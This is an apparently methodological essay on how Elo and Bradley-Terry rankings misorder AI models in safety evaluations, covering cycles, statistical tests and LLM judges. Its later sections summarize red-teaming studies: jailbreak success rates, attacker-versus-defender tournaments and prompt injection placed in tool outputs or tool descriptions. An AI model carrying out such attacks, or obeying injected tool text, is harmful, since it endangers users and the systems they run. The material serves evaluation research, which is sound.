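If the first player wins 55% of its games (γ), the Elo order is wrong once the second player beats the third more than 65% of the time (δ). If γ is 60%, the threshold for δ rises to 80%. If γ is above two thirds, no value of δ can reverse the order. The reversal occurs in one sixth of all possible combinations of γ and δ, so it isn't limited to extreme cases.

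*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A, B and C compete in five sporting events, which could just as well be five categories of safety prompts. C finishes ahead of A in most events and ahead of B in most events. Elo still gives A and C the same rating, because A finishes ahead of B by a larger margin than C does.

Readers usually take a higher Elo score to mean that the model would win a direct comparison, and the conversion from scores to win rates encourages them to. A ranking that contradicts head-to-head results can therefore mislead them, though it is arguably wrong only if head-to-head wins define the correct order. A buyer who cares about performance against an average rival could reasonably prefer the second player in Bertrand's game.

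Strong stochastic transitivity rules out this error if the schedule is even. Transitivity of this kind means that a higher-ranked model does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so its average win rate can't be lower. With an uneven schedule, Elo can still get the order wrong.

Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players who satisfy the strong condition, with player 1 the best and player 5 the worst. Only four pairs meet:

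| Pairing | Win rate of the first-named player | Difference in Elo scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% | 798 |
| 2 against 4 | 70% | 147 |
| 4 against 5 | 51% | 7 |
| 3 against 5 | 99% | 798 |

Players 2 and 3 never meet, so the gap between their scores depends on the games that link them through players 4 and 5. Player 3 is 798 points above player 5, while player 2 is only 154 above. This puts player 3 ahead of player 2 by 644 points, which implies that player 3 would win about 98% of their games, but player 2 would actually win 60%.

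Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games on this schedule and computed bootstrap intervals. Relative to player 5, player 2's interval ran from about 125 to 203 points, and player 3's from about 726 to 813. These intervals don't overlap, so they would give an analyst no reason to doubt the order.

### Adding copies of a model changes the other models' scores

Developers often enter several versions of one model on a leaderboard. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent's Elo rating rises if someone adds many copies of an agent it beats. In the running example, one extra copy is enough to change the order, even when every pair meets equally often:

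| Models in the pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | +23 | 0 | −23 |
| With a second copy of A | +17 | −35 | 0 |
| With a second copy of B | +53 | 0 | −53 |
| With a second copy of C | 0 | +35 | −17 |

Adding a second copy of C moves B from second place to first, because B usually beats C and now faces it twice as often. This is another example of schedule dependence, since a copy affects the other models' scores just as scheduling more comparisons against the original would.

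Lanctot and colleagues show that copies also distort predictions when there is no cycle. In their example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each and equal numbers of games between each pair, Elo gives A a 78% chance of beating C. They report that with ten copies of B, this prediction falls to 63%. As the number of copies grows, it approaches 57%, the figure one would get from A's and C's results against B alone.

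Copies can also help a developer even when additivity holds. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and that developers want their best entry to rank first. Each copy collects its own votes, which gives the developer another chance at a lucky score. This advantage disappears with unlimited votes, whereas the shifts in the table above remain.

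Redundant prompts can also change a ranking. If the test at the start of this section had twice as many fraud prompts, B would come first, since it is the best model on fraud. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 500 real prompts and 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also acted as the judge, ranked first at the start. Adding 250 redundant copies of prompts on which it did badly pushed it well down the Elo ranking. In a safety benchmark, a template that generates hundreds of similar prompts could accidentally shift the ranking in the same way.

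Win rates also fail to add up when related models are compared directly, because the stronger model tends to win more often than the scores imply. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Excluding ties, the log-odds between two versions of a model were 1.37 times as large as their scores implied. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, excluding ties, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

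One explanation is that related models share most of their quirks, which cancel out in a head-to-head comparison. The vote then depends on their few differences, so even a modest improvement shows up consistently. The figure for versions is the least certain of the three. It comes from only 17 pairs of models and falls to 1.21 when the analysis includes ties, and data from 2025 gave 1.24 with an interval that included 1.

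If the same is true of safety comparisons, an Elo score would understate the difference between a model and its predecessor, the difference developers most often advertise. Comparing the two directly avoids the problem. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between related models to within three percentage points. Votes from matchups with other models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many there were.

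### Why Elo often predicts well anyway

These failures do less damage in practice than the examples suggest. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight data sets: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Renju, the card game Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena. They split each set in two, learned extra features from one half and checked whether these improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other half. If the model were correct, any improvement would be due to chance. The test rejected the model on all eight, though for Chatbot Arena it did so only with features designed to capture cyclic patterns.

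They then used several methods to predict each game from the earlier ones. Elo or a close relative (Glicko or TrueSkill) had the lowest loss on every data set except Hearthstone. The alternatives were a method that gives each player several numbers, which lets it represent cycles, and a table of win rates for each pair. On Chatbot Arena the losses were almost the same, at 0.6607 for Elo, 0.6611 for the method with several numbers and 0.6619 for the table.

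Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a method's total loss into the error that would remain even with the best possible settings and the error added by estimating those settings from the data. When win rates aren't additive, Elo has more of the first kind of error, but it has far fewer numbers to estimate. For the 129 models in their Chatbot Arena data, Elo requires 129 numbers, while a table of win rates for every pair requires 8,256. The error from estimation matters more when data are sparse, and the richer methods tended to outperform Elo only when players had upwards of about 1,000 games each.

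Chatbot Arena had about 23,000 battles per model, so sparse data can't be the whole explanation there. The best possible fit with several numbers per model was hardly better than the best Bradley-Terry fit, which suggests that the departures from additivity are real but small. Bakshi and colleagues similarly found that methods that learned such departures from the votes alone improved overall predictions by at most 0.02% and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs they hadn't seen. Correcting the scores for family relationships moved no model by more than eight Elo points. In another Arena data set, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time, but the win rates did not meet stricter conditions.

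This is good evidence that a single score works fairly well for general chat preferences, but weaker evidence that one works for safety. None of these data sets measures safety, and a model can be strict about weapons but lax about fraud, which has no close parallel in chess.

Good average prediction doesn't guarantee a correct order either, although the two tend to go together in Tang and colleagues' simulations. Ranking two close models in the wrong order barely increases the prediction loss. If A's true win rate against B is 52% and the scores imply 48%, the average loss on that pair rises by 0.003. If the pair is one of 45 that meet equally often, the overall loss rises by 0.00007, far less than the difference in loss between Elo and the closest competing method on Chatbot Arena.

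The average also covers only the comparisons that took place. In the five-player example, the final scores exactly predict the win rates of all four scheduled pairs, so no method could have a lower expected loss on that schedule. The scores still put players 2 and 3 in the wrong order.

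## Telling a real cycle from chance

A cycle in the results doesn't prove that the true win rates form one. Suppose three models are equally good and each pair meets an odd number of times, so one model in the pair always finishes ahead. Each pair's winner is then a coin toss, so there are eight equally likely outcomes across the three pairs. Two of these are cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse), so chance alone produces a cycle one time in four. More comparisons per pair don't lower this figure, because the winner between two equal models is still a coin toss.

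Ten models form 120 sets of three, and if the models are equally good, about 30 of those sets will be cycles on average. Chance can also produce cycles when the models have a true order. Suppose each of ten models beats the next 55% of the time, and these 5-point advantages add up, so that a model beats the one two places below it 60% of the time. If every pair meets 101 times, the results will contain about 0.4 false cycles on average, most of them among three consecutive models.

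### The cost of confirming a cycle

Confirming a cycle means showing that all three win rates exceed one half. If the researchers name the cycle in advance, they can run a one-sided test on each pair at the ordinary 5% level, with no correction for running three tests. If the cycle isn't real, at least one of the win rates is one half or lower, and that pair has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all three pass is also at most 5%.

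The difficulty is that all three tests must succeed. For an 80% chance of that, each needs a 92.8% chance, so the formula for two models becomes

n = (0.5 × 1.645 + 1.463 × √(p(1 − p)))² / Δ²

If each model beats the next 60% of the time, detecting the cycle takes about 240 decisive comparisons per pair, or a little over 700 in total. With 100 per pair, a real cycle of this strength would pass all three tests only about a quarter of the time.

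More often, someone notices a cycle in a finished leaderboard and wants to know whether it is real. A 5% test on the same results can't confirm it, because with enough models some cycle will look convincing by luck. One solution is to correct the test for the number of pairs on the leaderboard, as the last column of the table does for ten models, which have 45 pairs.

| Win rate of each model over the next | Comparisons per pair, cycle named in advance | Comparisons per pair, cycle found among ten models |
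|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 130 |
| 67% | 80 | 190 |
| 60% | 240 | 550 |
| 55% | 960 | 2,200 |

Collecting 550 comparisons for each of the 45 pairs would take almost 25,000 in total. Researchers can instead use the leaderboard to find three models that may form a cycle, then run 700 new comparisons among them.

### What theory says about testing for an order

Instead of testing one suspected cycle, a researcher can ask whether any order of the models exists at all, which is the condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *On testing transitivity in online preference learning*, study tests that collect comparisons until they can answer yes or no. They assume that every gap is larger than some known Δ. Their simplest test compares each pair a fixed number of times, notes who is ahead, and checks whether these results contain a cycle. The number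 per pair is

ln(number of pairs / δ) / (2Δ²)

where δ is the accepted probability of a wrong answer. For three models, a gap of 0.10 and a 5% error rate, this comes to 205 comparisons per pair. Stopping each match once one model has a lead of 11 reduces the average to about 54.

These numbers are lower than 240 because of the assumption about the gaps. If the three models are equal, the test still produces a false cycle a quarter of the time. The test suits researchers who have good reason to rule out near-ties, but those comparing leading models on safety rarely do.

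For m models, Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons any such test needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to m²/Δ², and that their own test is within a factor of log m of this. Finding an order takes only about m log m comparisons for a fixed gap. Checking that the order exists takes more because almost any pair could complete a cycle. Some pairs can be skipped. For example, if B beats both A and C, no result between A and C can create a cycle. But when an order exists among ten models, the test can skip at most three of the 45 pairs this way. When no order exists, the test can end much sooner, because one confirmed cycle is enough to rule an order out.

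Testing strong stochastic transitivity is harder still. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 60% of the time. The strong condition holds if A beats C exactly 60% of the time and fails if the figure is 59.9%. A test that must be reliable in both cases needs more comparisons the closer the failing figure is to 60%, and the proof shows that the expected number is infinite in the worst case. Data can still reveal a clear violation, but no finite test can certify that the condition holds exactly, so a practical test needs a stated tolerance.

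A ranking method can also check as it runs whether any model beats all the others. The method in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in dueling bandits* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues, 2021) searches for such a model and can stop without naming a winner once the comparisons give enough confidence that none exists. The number of comparisons it needs is within logarithmic factors of the minimum.

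### Testing the Bradley-Terry fit

Showing that Elo scores don't fit the results takes less data than confirming a cycle. If the scores fit, the log-odds of winning sum to zero around a loop of three models. In a cycle where each model beats the next 60% of the time, they sum to 1.22. About 66 comparisons per pair give an 80% chance of detecting this difference, while confirming the cycle with the same probability takes 240. The test of fit needs fewer because it combines the deviations from all three pairs, whereas confirming the cycle requires each pair's result to be convincing by itself.

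The same test also detects misfit when there is no cycle. For the first section's table of three hypothetical models, about 81 comparisons per pair would be enough to detect it. A significant misfit is therefore a reason to look for a cycle, but not evidence that one exists.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, work out how small a misfit any test can detect. They measure it, roughly, as the typical difference between the true win rates and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model. When all n models meet each other k times, the smallest detectable misfit is of the order of

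1 / √(nk)

Halving the smallest misfit the test can detect takes four times as many comparisons per pair. Having more models also helps, because the test pools small discrepancies from many pairs. The result doesn't include the constant needed to calculate a sample size. It also concerns the average misfit across the whole table, which a strong cycle among three of a hundred models would hardly change.

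Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the test to any statistical model that gives each system one score and converts score differences into win rates by a fixed curve. The test fits the scores to half the data and measures the discrepancy in the other half. They applied it to Chatbot Arena votes, starting with the five AI models that had the most data and working up to 21. For small groups, the discrepancy exceeded the threshold in about 10% of random splits, compared with the 5% expected if the statistical model were correct. For all 21, it did so in around 60%. They conclude that the statistical model fits groups of about nine AI models well.

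That conclusion may be too simple, because by their own theory the test becomes more sensitive as models are added, so more rejections needn't mean a worse fit. They also kept the two orders of presentation separate, and a preference for the answer shown first would count as misfit even if the models themselves fitted perfectly. With enough votes, a test will reject the Bradley-Terry model for departures that hardly matter. For example, Bakshi and colleagues found misfit between related models, but correcting it barely changed the ranking.

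Scores can also pass a test of fit because the data couldn't have revealed a misfit. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* proves that its tests, which measure the cyclic part of the results, have no power if the compared pairs form a tree, where the scores always fit exactly. The earlier example of five players and four pairings would therefore have passed, even though its order was wrong. These tests can detect misfit only if the data include three models that have all met each other and whose log-odds around the loop don't sum to zero.

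### How orderly categories combine into a cycle

A mixture of prompt categories is an obvious possible explanation for a confirmed cycle, as in the earlier example with weapons, fraud and self-harm. If those three categories were equally common, each model would beat the next in two thirds of comparisons. The cycle exists as long as each category makes up less than half of the prompts. If one category makes up more than half, the overall ranking is the same as the ranking within that category.

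Noise within the categories weakens the cycle. If the higher-ranked model in each category wins only 80% of the time, each model beats the next in (2/3) × 80% + (1/3) × 20% = 60% of all comparisons. An evaluator who suspects that conflicting category orders cause the cycle can look at each category separately. An 80% win rate takes about 20 decisive comparisons to detect. With 20 per pair in each category, the evaluator may therefore see three clear and conflicting orders well before 240 mixed comparisons confirm the cycle.

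Some safety benchmarks can't produce a cycle. If a judge labels each answer safe or unsafe on its own, and all the models answer the same prompts, then A's wins over B minus its losses equal A's number of safe answers minus B's. These differences sum to zero around any loop, so they can't all be positive, as a cycle would require. Finer grades make cycles possible. Suppose that on three prompts A gets grades of 3, 1 and 2, B gets 2, 3 and 1, and C gets 1, 2 and 3. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two prompts out of three, although all three models have the same average grade.

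### Cycles in a judge's preferences

A judge can also contradict itself on a single prompt by preferring A's answer to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. These contradictions don't necessarily produce a cycle among the models, because they may run in both directions and cancel out over a whole test. A judge that never contradicts itself can still produce a cycle among the models through the mixture of categories just described.

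Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured both kinds. They used answers from 20 models to the prompts in AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two older OpenAI models, were the judges. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its preferences.

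GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each judged four sets of three models, prompt by prompt. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the models were far apart and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts in all four sets, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. The order of the answers affected at least one of its three preferences on over 96% of prompts, so its verdicts carried little information about quality. GPT-4-Turbo also contradicted itself on some prompts where swapping the answers made no difference, so order doesn't fully explain its inconsistency.

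The contradictions largely disappeared at the level of whole models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and both orders averaged, none of the 1,140 sets of three models formed a cycle. A few cycles appeared when the researchers showed the judge each pair only once, in a random order. They also report mild departures from additivity. GPT-4-Turbo, which was a contestant as well as the judge, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If win rates were additive, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Even with a thousand independent wins and losses per pair, this gap would be only about 1.6 standard errors, so the example alone is weak evidence.

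Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply an older measure of a judge's consistency, which Kendall and Smith introduced. It starts from one verdict per pair and counts the cycles of three:

T = (number of sets of three) − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

where sᵢ is the number of items that item i beat. The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest possible number of cycles. For ten items T_max is 40, so a judge that tosses coins and produces 30 cycles scores 0.25 on average. A judge with no cycles scores 1.

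Pokharel and colleagues had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models compare people in need of housing services or emergency care. They measured how consistent the verdicts were within each run and how closely the rankings from separate runs agreed. Llama always came first on consistency, while Qwen came first on agreement. The two measures can differ because a judge that picks a random order at the start of each run never contradicts itself within that run, yet its rankings are worthless. A judge with a steady bias would do well on both measures, so neither can establish that a safety judge is right.

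*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that such contradictions are more than noise. The study tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each: which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit. It presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled each version repeatedly.

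For every set of three items, the researchers calculated how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires. They simulated how large the average shortfall would be if each model had one underlying ranking plus noise. The observed shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. When they repeated the test within a single wording and presentation order, the difference was significant for every model and task (p < 0.01). For example, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

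Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model draws on several orders, each consistent by itself, much as a test may mix several categories. A statistical model with this structure predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley-Terry fit. But it can't explain every violation, because it settled on one order for Gemma 3 12B in three of the four tasks, and Gemma's choices violated the strong condition in those tasks too. Choices can also violate the strong condition without forming a cycle. The cycles here are in how a language model ranks jokes or people, so they show how a model judge could go wrong, but not whether the models it judges have an order.

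### Tournament schedules for model judges

AlpacaEval normally compares every model with one fixed baseline, which can't reveal a cycle because the other models are never compared with each other. Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. They attribute the changes in rank to intransitivity, though chance would also reorder models that are nearly equal.

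Some researchers recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. In a test that used Chatbot Arena's ranking as the reference and corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, this method reduced the number of model pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13 out of 190.

In a round robin, each new model has to play more opponents as the leaderboard grows, so they also propose a version of the Swiss system from chess, where players meet opponents with similar results. After each match, the fit updates the new model's score, and its next opponent is one with a score close to that. Placing the twentieth model takes five opponents instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the round robin.

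Using a Swiss schedule to save comparisons makes cycles harder to find. Building a 20-model leaderboard this way, one model at a time, covers about 70 of the 190 pairs. If those pairs were a random selection, only about 5% of the sets of three models would have all three pairs compared. A sensible compromise is to place the models with the Swiss schedule, then run all the missing pairs among the few models whose order matters.

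### Checks for a finished leaderboard

Three checks use only the results that went into the scores. In the earlier 60% cycle, with 240 comparisons per pair, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same score, so it predicts 120 wins for each model in every pairing. The model that wins more often in each pairing actually wins about 144.

The standardized residual of a pair is

(actual wins − predicted wins) / √(n × p(1 − p))

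where p is the predicted win rate. Here it is 24/7.75, or 3.1, for each pair. A value above 2 would be unusual for one pair chosen in advance, but a leaderboard of ten models has 45 residuals, and a threshold that allows for all of them is about 3.3. The largest residual could therefore miss this cycle. Residuals are good at pointing to the particular pair that the scores describe badly, such as a model and its predecessor.

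The cyclic residual adds the log-odds around the loop, which combines the three discrepancies into one number. That sum is about 5.3 standard errors from zero, so this check detects the cycle easily. For a whole leaderboard, the usual version adds up the squared differences between observed and fitted log-odds, weighted by the amount of data. Its threshold should come from simulating results from the fitted scores.

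An evaluator can test whether the scores predict new results as well as each pair's raw win rate does by fitting both to part of the data and calculating their log loss on the rest. In this example, the scores have a loss of 0.693 per comparison, while a correct 60% prediction would have a loss of 0.673. If the raw win rates predict better, the scores are missing a real pattern. But the scores may predict better simply because there is too little data to estimate each win rate accurately. With 20 models and 20 comparisons per pair, estimating 190 separate win rates adds about 0.02 more to the loss than estimating 20 scores. Missing a 60% cycle adds about the same amount to the scores' loss, so the scores would still predict better unless the misfit were larger.

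In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) used these three checks and a fourth measure of overall fit to test a way of removing inconsistent verdicts. They generated four paraphrases of each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench and had a judge compare 20 models on all 400 versions, including the originals. They then counted the cycles of three and four models on each version and kept the versions with the fewest. The table shows how many of the eight question categories triggered warnings with GPT-5 as the judge and with Prometheus, an open model built for judging.

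| Judge | Versions kept | Two or more warnings | One warning | No warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | All | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | Fewest cycles overall | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | Fewest cycles for each question | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Prometheus | All | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Prometheus | Fewest cycles overall | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Prometheus | Fewest cycles for each question | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Filtering eliminated the two most serious cases with GPT-5, but the results with Prometheus were mixed. On average, the Bradley-Terry scores predicted held-out results better than the raw win rates did in every row. Filtering by fewest cycles overall also brought the rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the average rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.89 with GPT-5 and from 0.83 to 0.86 with Prometheus.

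Some of the drop in warnings is automatic, because removing the verdicts with the most cycles leaves data with fewer cycles. The better agreement with human votes is stronger evidence, since the filter didn't use those votes. But filtering can only remove a judge's contradictions on single prompts. A cycle can also arise because the models rank in conflicting orders in different categories. The verdicts on each prompt may then be consistent, so the filter would keep them all and the cycle would remain.

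### No confirmed cycle among models ranked on safety

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a confirmed cycle among models ranked on safety. This is weak evidence that none exists, because few safety comparisons could have revealed one. If The Safety Arena's first 500 votes covered ten models, each pair had about 11 votes. Confirming a cycle named in advance, in which each model beats the next 60% of the time, takes 240 votes per pair. Benchmarks with many thousands of prompts often label each answer safe or unsafe, which makes a cycle impossible. A large round robin would have the best chance of finding one if a judge compared answers directly and the researchers published the wins and losses for every pair in every category.

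## Ranking attackers and defenders from red-team matchups

In red-team matchups, attackers face only defenders, so no three systems can form a cycle in which each beats the next. A single score per system can still fit the results poorly, because the order of the defenders may change with the attacker, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

### A check on two attackers and two defenders

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that an attack succeeds equal the attacker's strength minus the defender's. When defenders X and Y face the same attacker, its strength cancels out of the difference between their log-odds. That difference must therefore be the same for every attacker, and two attackers are enough to check whether it is. Suppose two attacks succeed at these true rates:

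| Defender | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Even mix | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 60% | 35% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

On the Elo scale, X is 311 points ahead of Y against attack 1 and 141 points behind against attack 2. If all four pairings occur equally often, the fit puts X 40 points ahead against both attacks, which is far from the actual gap in both cases.

X is safer on an even mix of attacks. Each extra percentage point of attack 2 in the mix adds half a point to X's failure rate, so the two defenders fail equally often when attack 2 makes up 60% of attempts, and Y is safer above that share. The fitted scores change order at the same point, because they depend on the match schedule. Y is also safer in the worst case, when the attacker always picks the attack that works better.

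The check adds up log-odds around a loop of four systems, much as the cyclic residual does around a loop of three. Here, roughly 30 attempts per pairing give an 80% chance of detecting the misfit. As with a cycle, confirming the reversal takes more data, about 76 attempts per pairing, even if the researchers specify the reversal in advance.

### Separate strengths for models and prompts

In 2024, LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* launched with a leaderboard that gave each player, model and prompt its own score. LMSYS called its formula "Extended Elo":

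P(player wins) = e^player / (e^player + e^(model + prompt))

Each word in the formula stands for a strength. Ordinary Elo could handle the same game by treating every combination of model and prompt as a separate opponent, but this takes far more data. With 20 models and 500 prompts, there are 10,000 combinations, and 100,000 rounds would give each one only ten. Extended Elo estimates only 520 strengths, and the same 100,000 rounds would give it 5,000 for each model and 200 for each prompt.

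The saving depends on the formula's assumption of additivity, which means that a prompt that is harder for players to win against one model is harder by the same amount against every other. If one model is unusually weak on some prompts, the formula can't represent that and instead lowers the model's score on all prompts. The check above can detect this if two prompts replace the two attackers.

Extended Elo updates the scores after each round, so they depend on the order of the games, as in ordinary Elo. LMSYS didn't present the model scores as safety scores. Its announcement described easily persuaded models as more controllable, which could be good or bad depending on the use.

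### How well one strength per side fits published results

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models on 50 harmful requests. They used up to four attack methods per pair and kept the highest success rate. For each target, they then fitted a line that predicts the log-odds of success from the capability gap, which is the difference between the attacker's and the target's log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro. The median line was

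log-odds of success = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

An attacker as capable as its target would succeed 31% of the time. This rises to 72% if the attacker is one unit more capable than the target, and falls to 7% if the attacker is one unit less capable.

These results suggest that a single strength for each attacker and each target captures a lot, but they don't show that the Bradley-Terry model holds. The model requires the lines for different targets to be parallel, so that replacing a weak attacker with a strong one adds the same amount to the log-odds against every target. Panfilov and colleagues gave each target its own slope. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability predicted, but this doesn't by itself violate the model, since a fit could give them higher defensive strengths. The attack methods provide better evidence of an interaction, because two of the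 four methods did worse than the others overall but better against the more robust targets. Keeping only the best method for each attacker-target pair hides this reversal.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) used three models as both attackers and defenders, with 105 battles per pairing. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts in each battle and wins if any of them succeeds. The table shows the attackers' wins, with predictions from an additive fit in brackets.

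| Attacker | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (12.5) | 16 (14.9) | 22 (25.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 (3.8) | 7 (4.6) | 7 (8.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 (8.7) | 7 (10.5) | 24 (18.8) |

Each attacker won more often than predicted against its own model. But if the additive model were correct, chance would produce discrepancies this large about 16% of the time, so the totals give no good reason to reject it. They also can't separate the two best defenders. Opus lost 7.9% of its battles and GPT-5.4 lost 9.5%, and reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 5,000 battles per defender instead of 315. (With a broader definition of a successful attack, Opus does worse than GPT-5.4.)

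The totals combine 21 scenarios, and the defenders' ranking differs greatly between some of them. Jain and colleagues reran two scenarios where they had seen large differences, with 60 new battles per defender. When the task was to protect a secret left over from an earlier session, Opus lost 30 battles and Gemini lost three. When the attacker made false claims of authority, Opus lost none and Gemini lost 26. Neither weakness would be visible in an overall score, so a company choosing between these models would want to know which kind of attack its product is likely to face.

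The clearest reversal between attackers comes from a competition that Amazon ran for university teams. Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, describe tournaments between five automated attackers and five coding assistants, with 200 conversations per pairing. An attack succeeded if the assistant produced vulnerable code or helped with a cyberattack. These are the attack success rates from the third tournament, in percent:

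| Defender | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 | Attacker 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 44.5 | 15.5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 14.6 |
| D2 | 65.5 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 17.1 |
| D3 | 38.5 | 17.5 | 36 | 22.5 | 10.5 | 25.0 |
| D4 | 61.5 | 19 | 16 | 23.5 | 11.5 | 26.3 |
| D5 | 83.5 | 60.5 | 35.5 | 35 | 39.5 | 50.8 |

D1 did much better than D2 against attacker 1, but worse against attackers 3, 4 and 5. Those three succeeded in 26 of 600 conversations with D1 and 4 of 600 with D2. If the results were additive, the two defenders' rates against attacker 1 and D1's rate against attacker 3 would imply about 30 successes for attacker 3 against D2, but it had two.

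D1 has the better average only because of attacker 1. If that team had not entered, D2 would have averaged 5.0% and D1 7.1%. One possible reason for the interaction is that attackers could probe each defender in 200 unscored conversations before the tournament. An attacker that adapts to each opponent behaves somewhat differently in each pairing, so there may be no single strength to estimate.

### The same attack through a different entrance

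In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as agents that use software tools. They kept the text of each attack fixed and changed only whether it appeared in a tool's output or in the tool's description.

In tool outputs, the attacks succeeded 54.9% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 8.8% of the time against Gemini-3-Flash. In tool descriptions, the rates were 6.8% and 74.6%. Gemini was therefore about 440 Elo points safer than GPT-4.1 in the first test and 640 points less safe in the second.

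Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two tests. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 39 pairs on average, so knowing the order on one surface barely helps predict the order on the other. Some reversals may be due to chance, since several models had similar rates. Ranking models by their worse surface changed the order of fewer pairs relative to the tool-output ranking, 15 of 78, because tool outputs were already the worse surface for many models.

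Chance can't explain the overall pattern. Sakib and colleagues fitted the results of 6,830 attempts with and without a separate surface effect for each model. Including those effects improved the fit by 1,036, on a scale where chance alone would give about 12. Attempts that share a task aren't independent, but the evidence would still be overwhelming if the effective sample were a tenth as large. The interaction between models and the attacker's goals was even larger, so a test also needs a variety of goals.

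How well a defense works can also depend on where the attack is placed. In a smaller set of tests, repeating the user's request to the model reduced the success rate of attacks in tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%. Attacks in tool descriptions succeeded 54.6% of the time with this defense and 51.1% without it. An evaluator who tested only tool outputs would have recommended a defense that didn't help against the attacks that succeeded more often.

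### Average or worst case

An average success rate describes a defender's risk from a particular mix of attacks. It is useful if the defender will face a similar mix, for example when most attackers reuse public methods without knowing which model they are attacking. If an attacker can try several methods and keep the best one, the defender's risk is closer to the worst case.

Sahai and colleagues report that the Amazon competition ranked defenders by their average score multiplied by the fourth power of a usefulness measure, so that a defender couldn't win by refusing everything. In the first tournament, a defender that stopped 87% of attacks came fourth because its usefulness had fallen to 75% of the base model's.

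Ranking by worst case would have changed the winner of the third tournament. D3 had the lowest worst-case rate, 38.5%, compared with 44.5% for D1. But every defender's worst result came against attacker 1, so this ranking uses only a fifth of the conversations. The difference between D3 and D1 is not statistically significant, and reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,050 conversations per defender against attacker 1 alone.

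D3's rates also include 119 conversations in which its own system failed, which the organizers counted as successful attacks. Excluding them lowers D3's average from 25% to 14.9%, level with D1's, which moves D3 from third to joint first on average. D3's rate against attacker 1 also falls to 29%, well below D1's.

The highest of several noisy rates tends to be too high. If five attackers each have a true success rate of 10% against a defender and each make 30 attempts, the highest observed rate will average about 17%. A defender that faces more attackers will look worse by chance alone, unless the evaluator uses one set of attempts to find the most dangerous attacker and a fresh set to measure its success rate. Earlier results can help with the search. Sakib and colleagues could identify a model's weaker surface in one group of tasks from its results in three other groups in three quarters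 of cases.

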